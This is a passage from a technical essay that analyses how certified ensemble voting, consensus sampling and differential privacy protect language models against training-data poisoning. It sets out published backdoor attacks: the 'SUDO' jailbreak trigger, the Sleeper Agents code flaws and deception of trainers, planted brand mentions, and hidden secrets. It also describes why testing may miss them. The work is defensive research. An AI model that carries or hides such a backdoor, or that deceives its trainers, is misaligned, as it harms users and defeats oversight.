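Dividing the data gives each model less clean training. In the tool-calling experiment, each shard model trained on 100 examples, whereas a single model would have trained on all 50,000. If general clean data removes backdoors only gradually, a backdoor that would fade in the single model could survive in all 500 shard models. A larger ensemble would then have a larger maximum radius but would also be more likely to preserve a backdoor from the pretrained model.

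Ghitu and Wicker trained these models with adapters, which leave the pretrained parameters fixed and add a small trainable correction to them. For a 2,000 by 2,000 matrix, which contains 4 million numbers, an adapter of the size they used has 32,000 trainable numbers. The correction can still change behavior considerably. In Souly and colleagues' last experiment, which also used adapters, the German backdoor nearly vanished. So the content of the 100 examples matters as well as their number.

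Light fine-tuning also makes the certified radius harder to interpret, because shard models may agree on an answer that the pretrained model would have given anyway. The published figures are consistent with this. The pretrained model chose the right tool on 40% of prompts and the ensemble on 67%, so fine-tuning must have changed the answer on at least 27% of prompts, but it may have changed nothing on the other 73%. The median radius of 249 requires near-unanimity on only half of the prompts, and fine-tuning may not have changed the answer on any of them.

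When Ghitu and Wicker trained only the last three layers, the models had more in common, yet the median radius fell from 249 to 163. It would be expected to rise if the shared starting point were the main source of agreement. But limited training may have left many models about equally likely to give an old answer or a new one, and small differences between shards could then split the vote.

Several experiments would separate the two sources of agreement:

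- **Compare with the pretrained model.** Report the certified radii separately for prompts where fine-tuning changed the answer and prompts where it did not. This needs no new training.
- **Change the starting point.** Fine-tune pretrained models from two developers on every shard. If models with the same start and different shards agree much more often than models with different starts and the same shard, most of the agreement comes from the start.
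- **Plant a harmless backdoor.** Teach the pretrained model to call a particular harmless tool when it sees a trigger, fine-tune the 500 shard models as usual, and count the votes on triggered prompts.

The last experiment measures the danger directly, and it would take little compute because the fine-tuning is so light. Zhang and colleagues similarly propose that developers include harmless backdoors in large pretraining runs and check which ones survive to the end.

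### Shared teachers and copied pages

Developers often use one language model, the teacher, to write training examples for other models. If one teacher writes the fine-tuning data for every shard, a single poisoned document in the teacher's training data could affect all of the examples. A hash function would still put each example in one shard, but the budget would cover changes to the examples rather than changes to the teacher's training data.

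Inspecting the examples may not reveal the problem. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues had a teacher model with a preference for owls generate sequences of numbers. Student models fine-tuned on those numbers also came to prefer owls, but the effect did not appear when the teacher and student started from different models. If the teacher and all the shard models come from the same pretrained model, they meet this condition, and the same hidden influence could reach every shard.

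A teacher from another model family would avoid that effect, but it could still write visibly harmful examples. The counting proof covers the teachers only if each shard has its own, trained on that shard's data alone. These teachers would all still need a clean pretrained model.

Copied pages cause a different problem, because a hash function assigns pages to shards as if they were unrelated even when they differ by only one character. Slightly altered copies of a page therefore spread over many shards. The proof remains valid because each copy counts as one unit of the budget. But a developer who sets the budget by estimating how many pages an attacker can write may set it far too low, since other websites could copy the attacker's page. With 500 shards, 250 copies would reach about 197 of them on average, and 350 would reach about 252, a majority.

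Removing near-duplicates before dividing the data can break the proof. If the software keeps only one page from each group of similar pages, a poisoned page that resembles many clean ones could cause it to discard them all, so a single insertion would change many shards. A safer method is to ignore capitalization, punctuation and spacing, hash the remaining text, and use the hash to assign the page to a shard. Each page's shard then depends only on that page, but the method catches only duplicates with trivial differences.

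A judge that labels the answers of all the shard models is another shared part, with the common-mode failure described earlier.

### Several pretrained models

The counting proof can also cover poisoning of the pretrained model if the ensemble uses several pretrained models. Suppose 500 shard models are split into equal groups, and each group starts from a different pretrained model. A poisoned pretrained model can at worst control every vote in its group, so it counts as that many changed votes. The table shows how many insertions or deletions in the fine-tuning data the ensemble can withstand, besides the poisoned pretrained models, when all 500 shard models agree. These figures follow from the usual margin rule.

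| Number of pretrained models | None poisoned | One poisoned | Two poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 249 | No guarantee | – |
| 5 | 249 | 149 | 49 |
| 10 | 249 | 199 | 149 |

The developer does not need to know which pretrained model is poisoned. If there are five and at most one is poisoned, the backdoored file agent would get at most 100 planted votes from them.

The simplest way to get different pretrained models is to use ones from different developers. Kalai and colleagues expect models from different groups, or with different training methods, to be more likely to fail independently. However, it is difficult to get such models to agree. Their tokenizers divide text differently, so they cannot vote token by token without a common unit such as a word or character, though they can still vote on tool names and other labels. Low overlap between the models remains the obstacle to consensus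 sampling. Kalai and colleagues mention giving one model several sets of instructions to add variety while keeping overlap, but every version would contain any backdoor in that model.

Models from different developers also share many mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question had four options and the models picked among the wrong ones at random, the rate would be about 33%. More accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers.

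These figures measure ordinary errors rather than backdoors, so they do not give the chance that two developers' models contain the same planted behavior. But the shared training data that may cause some of the errors would also carry poison. Zhang and colleagues point out that Wikipedia is in virtually every pretraining dataset. An attacker who manipulates its articles at the right moment could reach all five developers at once, which would break the assumption that at most one or two models are poisoned.

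To rule this out, one developer could pretrain all the models on separate parts of the data, using a hash function to assign the documents. With ten parts, 260 billion tokens would give each model 26 billion, enough for about 1.3 billion parameters at the ratio Souly and colleagues used. This is a compromise between one shared model and the hundreds of tiny ones that full sharding requires. Each document reaches only one pretrained model, so the ensemble could withstand four poisoned pretraining documents and 49 changes to the fine-tuning data at the same time, again if every model agrees.

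Four documents is a small budget, but a practical attack would probably need many more, as with full sharding. If controlling one pretrained model takes about 250 documents, an attacker who knew the hash function would need about 1,250 to control five of the ten.

### A trusted or private starting point

A developer could instead keep a single pretrained model and train it only on text that the attacker cannot alter. Checking enough text by hand is impractical. At the same ratio, a billion-parameter model needs about 20 billion tokens, or roughly 15 billion words. One person reading 250 words a minute would need about 500 working years, and might still miss poison that does not contain the trigger. Text from before a certain date or from a few controlled sources is easier to trust, but training only on such text would leave the model with less knowledge.

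Kalai and colleagues suggest relying on a small model that is too limited to hide harmful content. Larger models could give it hints, as described earlier, or act as gatekeepers that check whether its answers are good enough. A gatekeeper with a backdoor could wrongly reject answers or let poor ones through, but it could not write the answers itself. Hints give a poisoned model more influence, since a hint can contain harmful advice.

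Pretraining with differential privacy would let the guarantee tolerate some poisoned pretraining data. For example, a developer could fine-tune the shard models from VaultGemma, which was pretrained this way. If a given backdoor would have a one-in-a-million chance of appearing without poisoning, there is at least a 99.7% chance that VaultGemma lacks it even with four poisoned pretraining sequences. The vote then protects the ensemble's answers against changes to the fine-tuning data. The guarantee still covers only a few poisoned pretraining sequences, and VaultGemma contains much less knowledge than a similar model pretrained without differential privacy.

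## Which of these guarantees would rule out a planted backdoor?

Whether a guarantee helps depends on what the attacker planted and how many training examples that took, as the five attacks below show. Each comparison assumes that the poison is in data the guarantee covers. None of the voting guarantees covers a backdoor in a shared pretrained model, so the comparisons leave that case out.

### Five backdoors

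Developers often train a chatbot to refuse harmful requests in two stages. Annotators pick the less harmful of two answers, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. Reinforcement learning then trains the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, studied a malicious annotator who ends harmful requests with the word "SUDO" and picks the more harmful answer. With 0.5% of the comparisons poisoned, or 212, the reward model scored the safer answer higher on 42.5% of test pairs with the trigger, down from 73.3%. Planting the backdoor in the chatbot itself took about 5%, or roughly 2,100 comparisons. The trigger then made the chatbot give harmful answers even on topics that had not come up in training. Without the trigger, the chatbot stayed as safe as before.

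The second backdoor inserts flaws into code when the prompt gives a certain year, as in Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024). The backdoor lasted longest in the largest models and in models trained to reason about deceiving their trainers. It persisted even after further training removed the written reasoning.

Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) designed the attack that Ghitu and Wicker ran against their ensemble, and described it in *PoisonBench*. The attack trains a model to mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration in response to the trigger "What do you think?" Fu and colleagues poisoned 3% of a preference dataset, about 4,800 examples, and the results varied greatly among the 22 models they tested. Across the four subjects, the trigger raised the share of answers that mentioned the subject by an average of 0.7 percentage points in Yi-1.5-9b and 82 points in Qwen-1.5-14b.

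A backdoor could also change one argument of a tool call. Ghitu and Wicker illustrate their certificates with an assistant that transfers money to a client. A poisoned assistant might call the right tool with the right amount but enter the attacker's account number. Ghitu and Wicker do not carry out this attack. In the nearest demonstrated case, which is more drastic, Hu and colleagues' poisoned agents ran a program of the attacker's choosing.

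The last backdoor hides a secret in output that looks normal. Kalai and colleagues used a scheme designed for text to hide card numbers in 150 images, and the decoder recovered the full number from every image. In theory, nobody without the key can feasibly tell such output from ordinary output. A program added the numbers while the model was generating, so the experiment does not show that poisoned training data could teach a model to hide secrets this way.

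### Seven guarantees against five attacks

The table uses three verdicts:

- **Ruled out:** No poisoning within the budget can cause the behavior. This assumes that the developer checks the vote on the prompt that arrives, and that a clean ensemble would not behave this way itself.
- **Limited:** Poisoning can raise the chance of the behavior by at most a stated factor.
- **Not addressed:** The guarantee can hold in full while the backdoor works every time.

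| Guarantee | Refusal switched off | Insecure code | Favored brand | Changed tool argument | Hidden secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact stability | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Validity for a named string | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed | Ruled out, if the developer can list the wrong values | Not addressed |
| Semantic vote | Ruled out | Not addressed | Not addressed | Ruled out | Not addressed |
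| Refusal or toxicity vote | Ruled out | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| Consensus sampling | Limited | Limited | Limited | Limited | Limited |
| Clean guide model | Limited, for off-topic answers | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| Differential privacy | Limited | Limited | Limited | Limited | Limited |

These verdicts are inferences from what each guarantee proves, and several of them need an argument.

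**Exact stability** rules out every backdoor because the user receives the text that a clean ensemble would have written. But such certificates rarely cover a whole answer. Ghitu and Wicker's ensemble of 20 models produced only about six tokens that were stable against a single poisoned example. Six tokens might cover a short tool call but are far too few for a program, so the system would abstain on most requests for code. The hidden secret could also leak through abstention. If poisoned shard models can control whether the system answers or abstains, they can send one bit per request.

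**Validity for a named string** fails against the favored brand, even though a developer could name the string "Tesla". The certificate covers the word only at one place in the answer, after one particular beginning, while a mention anywhere is enough for the attacker. Filtering the finished text for "Tesla" would work better, but it would also block honest mentions. In a tool call, by contrast, the format fixes what comes before the argument. If the payee must be one of 20 saved contacts, the developer can count the changes needed to produce each of the 19 wrong ones. If the assistant accepts any account number, the attacker can open a new account that no one has listed, so every digit has to be stable.

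**A semantic vote** would probably count a reply that mentions the brand as the same answer as one that doesn't, so it would miss the attack. Fu and colleagues had a language model revise normal answers to include a chosen subject "smoothly and naturally". In one of their examples, a reply about traveling from New York to California gains a remark about driving a Tesla. If the user had asked which car to buy, the brand would be the answer, and the vote would protect it. For code, a vote on test outputs misses any flaw that the tests do not trigger.

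**A refusal vote** is a good defense against Rando and Tramèr's attack, but only if each shard has its own reward model. If the developer trained one reward model on all the comparisons and used it for every shard, a malicious annotator could affect every model in the ensemble. The poisoning budget would also have to be very large. Rando and Tramèr altered about 2,100 existing comparisons, which counts as about 4,250 changes, so certification would take more than 8,500 shards. Their dataset would give each shard about five comparisons.

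Under **consensus sampling**, a trigger can unlock harmful answers at most R times as often as the clean models give them on average, where R is the maximum number of rounds. Adding "SUDO" to a prompt had no effect on models that Rando and Tramèr had trained on clean data, so the clean rate should be about the same with the trigger as without it. The limit is much less useful for code, because *Sleeper Agents* reported up to a fivefold increase in vulnerabilities, which a guarantee with R = 5 or more would permit. But it is useful against a specific rare flaw, such as a hidden password that clean models would write once in a billion programs. With R = 100, the chance of that flaw is at most one in ten million.

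**A clean guide model** is not given the prompt, so it cannot be used to check whether an answer pays the person the user named. Its limit is also too loose to block a planted brand name. The best threshold in Emde and colleagues' medical test allows 535 bits for a 100-token answer. If the guide assigns a car brand a probability a million times lower than that of the word it replaces, the brand uses only 20 of those bits. That also leaves plenty of room for a hidden message. For refusals, the guide helps only when the harmful answer is off-topic. The limit also applies to each text separately.

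Differential privacy can limit the brand attack where consensus sampling cannot, because its guarantee covers properties of the whole trained model. A clean model sometimes mentions Tesla, but clean training would hardly ever produce a model that mentions Tesla 50 times as often after "What do you think?" as without it. Under differential privacy, poisoning can multiply that small probability by at most the privacy factor. However, VaultGemma's guarantee covered only about four poisoned sequences, while Fu and colleagues poisoned about 4,800 examples.

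### Naming the harm or covering everything

Votes on a named string, a meaning or a refusal are the easiest to use on free text, but they don't cover most of the table. The developer has to think of each harm in advance, and it is easy to miss one. In their second type of attack, Fu and colleagues used a trigger that made answers less helpful without making them unsafe. When they screened Llama-3-8b's answers with Llama Guard, a classifier for unsafe content, the trigger still lowered the helpfulness score by 47.5 points, compared with 48.0 without screening. They suggest this is because the classifier mostly looks for safety problems.

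A developer could respond by adding a helpfulness test, then a brand test, then a code scanner. But the attacker can read the same list of checks and choose a backdoor behavior that none of them covers.

Exact stability, consensus sampling and differential privacy don't require such a list. But the first two lead to abstention on long answers, and differential privacy allows only a small poisoning budget and makes the model less knowledgeable.

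The guarantees work best overall for tool calls, because tool calls are short, a program can put their arguments in a standard form, and there is usually one right value. If a clean model would produce the attacker's ten-digit account number no more often than random digits would, its chance of doing so is at most one in ten billion. Consensus sampling with R = 100 then keeps the chance of producing that number to at most one in a hundred million. The limit is weaker for sending the money to another of the user's contacts, because even a clean model is more likely to make that mistake.

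### Why small biases are the hardest

A guarantee that limits a behavior to a multiple of its clean rate is weak when clean models often show that behavior. We can check this against a real attack using Fu and colleagues' counts from 8,552 answers by each version of Llama-3-8b. The table compares the poisoned model's rate of mentions with the highest average rate that consensus sampling would allow at R = 100 if the clean shard models behaved like Fu and colleagues' clean model.

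| Subject | Clean model | Poisoned model with trigger | Limit from consensus sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 5 answers (0.06%) | 485 answers (5.7%) | 5.8% |
| Trump | 36 answers (0.42%) | 7,397 answers (86%) | 42% |

The whole Tesla attack fits within the limit, and the Trump attack would only have to be half as effective.

The limit applies to each prompt separately, so it is stricter for some prompts than for others. A clean model almost never mentions Tesla when someone asks about trousers, so the limit there is close to zero. When someone asks about electric cars, a clean model might mention Tesla half the time, and any factor of two or more permits a mention every time. An advertiser would care most about questions like the one about electric cars.

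Smaller doses of poison produce effects that are harder still to rule out. Fu and colleagues varied the share of poisoned data from 0.01% to 5% and found that the logarithm of the mention rate rose roughly linearly with that share. For Tesla in Llama-3-8b, their fitted formula multiplies the rate by about 4.2 for each additional percentage point of poison. At 0.1%, or about 160 examples, it predicts an increase of 15%. Even differential privacy with an ε of 1 would allow a larger increase, since it lets a single change to the data multiply the rate by up to 2.7.

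Testing would probably not reveal such a bias either. A 15% rise means about six mentions in 8,552 answers instead of five. A standard comparison between the poisoned model and a clean one would need about 1.2 million answers from each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The tester would also already have to know the trigger and the brand.

Some attacks don't use a trigger. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes an experiment that adds text favoring one of two competing entities to the pretraining data of models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The test compares the probabilities a model assigns to two completions that differ only in which entity they name. Suppose a clean model gives the attacker's product a 45% chance and its rival 55%, and poisoning reverses the two. The product's chance has risen by a factor of only 1.22,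 but it is now the more likely completion.

Exact stability would rule out this change, but the shard models are also likely to disagree on a choice that close. If their votes split 11 to 9, the certified radius is 0 and the system abstains.

A backdoor may also cause harm that isn't visible in any single output. One answer that recommends the attacker's product may be good advice, and the damage appears only when millions of users get answers biased the same way. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that no set of unsafe outputs, U, can capture harms measured as disparities across many outputs.

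### A million triggered calls

Suppose a guarantee limits the chance of a harmful answer to one in ten thousand per call. Over a million triggered calls, the expected number of harmful answers can be as high as

1,000,000 × 0.0001 = 100.

If the calls are independent and each has the maximum 0.01% chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance that none of the million calls does so is 0.9999^1,000,000, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. An attacker who needs only one harmful answer would have an even chance of getting it within about 6,900 attempts.

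A million triggered calls is realistic for some triggers. "SUDO" appears mainly when an attacker types it, so the developer could limit the number of requests per user. But people ask "What do you think?" all the time. If the trigger is the current year and the system puts the date into every prompt, every call contains the trigger. A service that handles ten requests a second would reach a million such calls in 28 hours.

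To keep the total risk over a million calls below 1%, the risk per call has to be below one in a hundred million. With consensus sampling at R = 100, the clean models' own rate must then be at most one in ten billion. Confirming that rate by testing would take about 30 billion sampled answers with no failures.

An agent's risk accumulates over the calls it makes within a task. If the risk of a harmful action is at most 0.01% per call, an agent that makes 50 calls to finish a job has a risk of up to 0.5% per job, so 200 jobs containing the trigger could produce one harmful action on average. One may be enough for the attacker if it transfers money or publishes a password.

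Certificates from deterministic votes do not weaken with use, because every prompt faces the same worst case of k poisoned shards. The same is true across successive tokens, and across an agent's successive calls if its tools respond the same way each time. However, the chance of at least one abstention grows with the number of steps. If 99% of an agent's steps have a sufficient margin and the steps are independent, 61% of its 50-step jobs finish without an abstention.

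With differential privacy, the risk of a backdoor comes from training and does not change with the number of calls to the model. However, a model that does have the backdoor may respond to its trigger every time.

### Can testing replace a guarantee?

In the worst case, testing a model by submitting inputs can't rule out a planted backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved this for classifiers in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). In their construction, a company training a model for a client adds a check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The model changes its output whenever the input contains a valid signature. A client who can only submit inputs cannot feasibly find any on which the model behaves differently from a version without the check. The proof assumes that nobody can forge the signatures,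 as much of internet security does.

A client who could read the network's parameters might notice the signature check, but a second construction hides the backdoor from that client too. The company changes only the random numbers used in training, and the finished network looks honestly trained even to someone who has all its parameters and the training data. This proof covers a much simpler kind of learner than a language model, one that uses random Fourier features. It also assumes that a certain lattice problem is hard to solve.

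Both constructions show that no efficient test can find every possible backdoor. But they require control over the training process, which someone who can only add documents to a dataset doesn't have, so they don't show that poisoned text could install a signature check in a language model.

Kalai and colleagues cite proofs that no general method of inspecting output can reliably recognize planted vulnerabilities in code or hidden messages in text. With some schemes for hiding messages, removing the message necessarily changes the meaning of the text. Rewording often destroys simpler hidden messages, but those made with newer schemes can survive it.

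Inspecting the training data may not help either. Preference data is supposed to contain harmful requests and answers, because the reward model has to learn to reject them. Rando and Tramèr point out that searching for harmful content therefore can't identify the poison. Only the trigger and the reversed choice distinguish poisoned examples, and a reversed choice can look like the ordinary disagreement that often occurs between annotators.

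Defenders can reply that the backdoors researchers have actually planted are much cruder than the ones in these proofs. Several of Fu and colleagues' results support them:

- A tester may not need the exact trigger. In Llama-3-8b, the planted question lowered the helpfulness score by 48 points, and "What are your thoughts?", which was not in the poisoned data, still lowered it by 19.
- Filtering the data can help without any knowledge of the trigger. Training on only the 10% of examples that a filter scored highest reduced the drop in helpfulness from 48 points to 8.
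- Once the developer knows the trigger, removal is easy. Training the model to give normal answers to triggered prompts cut its mentions of Trump from 7,397 to 18.

Each of these has a limit. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned models to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. The models mostly ignored phrases that resembled the trigger, so testing a similar phrase would have revealed little. The filter discards 90% of the data, and an attacker who knows how it scores examples could write poison that scores well. The removal method needs the trigger, and the alternative that Fu and colleagues tested needs the poisoned examples, so a developer who has neither can't use either method.

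A trigger can also be a date that is still in the future when the model is tested. Fu and colleagues planted a backdoor that responded to the years 2024 and 2025 in the prompt, and it worked almost as well for 2026 and 2027, which never appeared in the training data. It had no effect for 2020 to 2023, so a developer who tested the model only with past dates would have missed it. Training on the test results can even make a backdoor harder to detect, as adversarial training did in *Sleeper Agents*.

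Evidence from 2026 gives little reason to treat a clean test result as proof that a model has no backdoor. In February, Ghitu and Wicker described earlier defenses for poisoned language models, including detection methods, as largely heuristic. In August, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* concluded that further training does not reliably remove a hidden malicious behavior that a model has already learned. It added that the *Sleeper Agents* experiments do not show how common models with such behavior are in practice.
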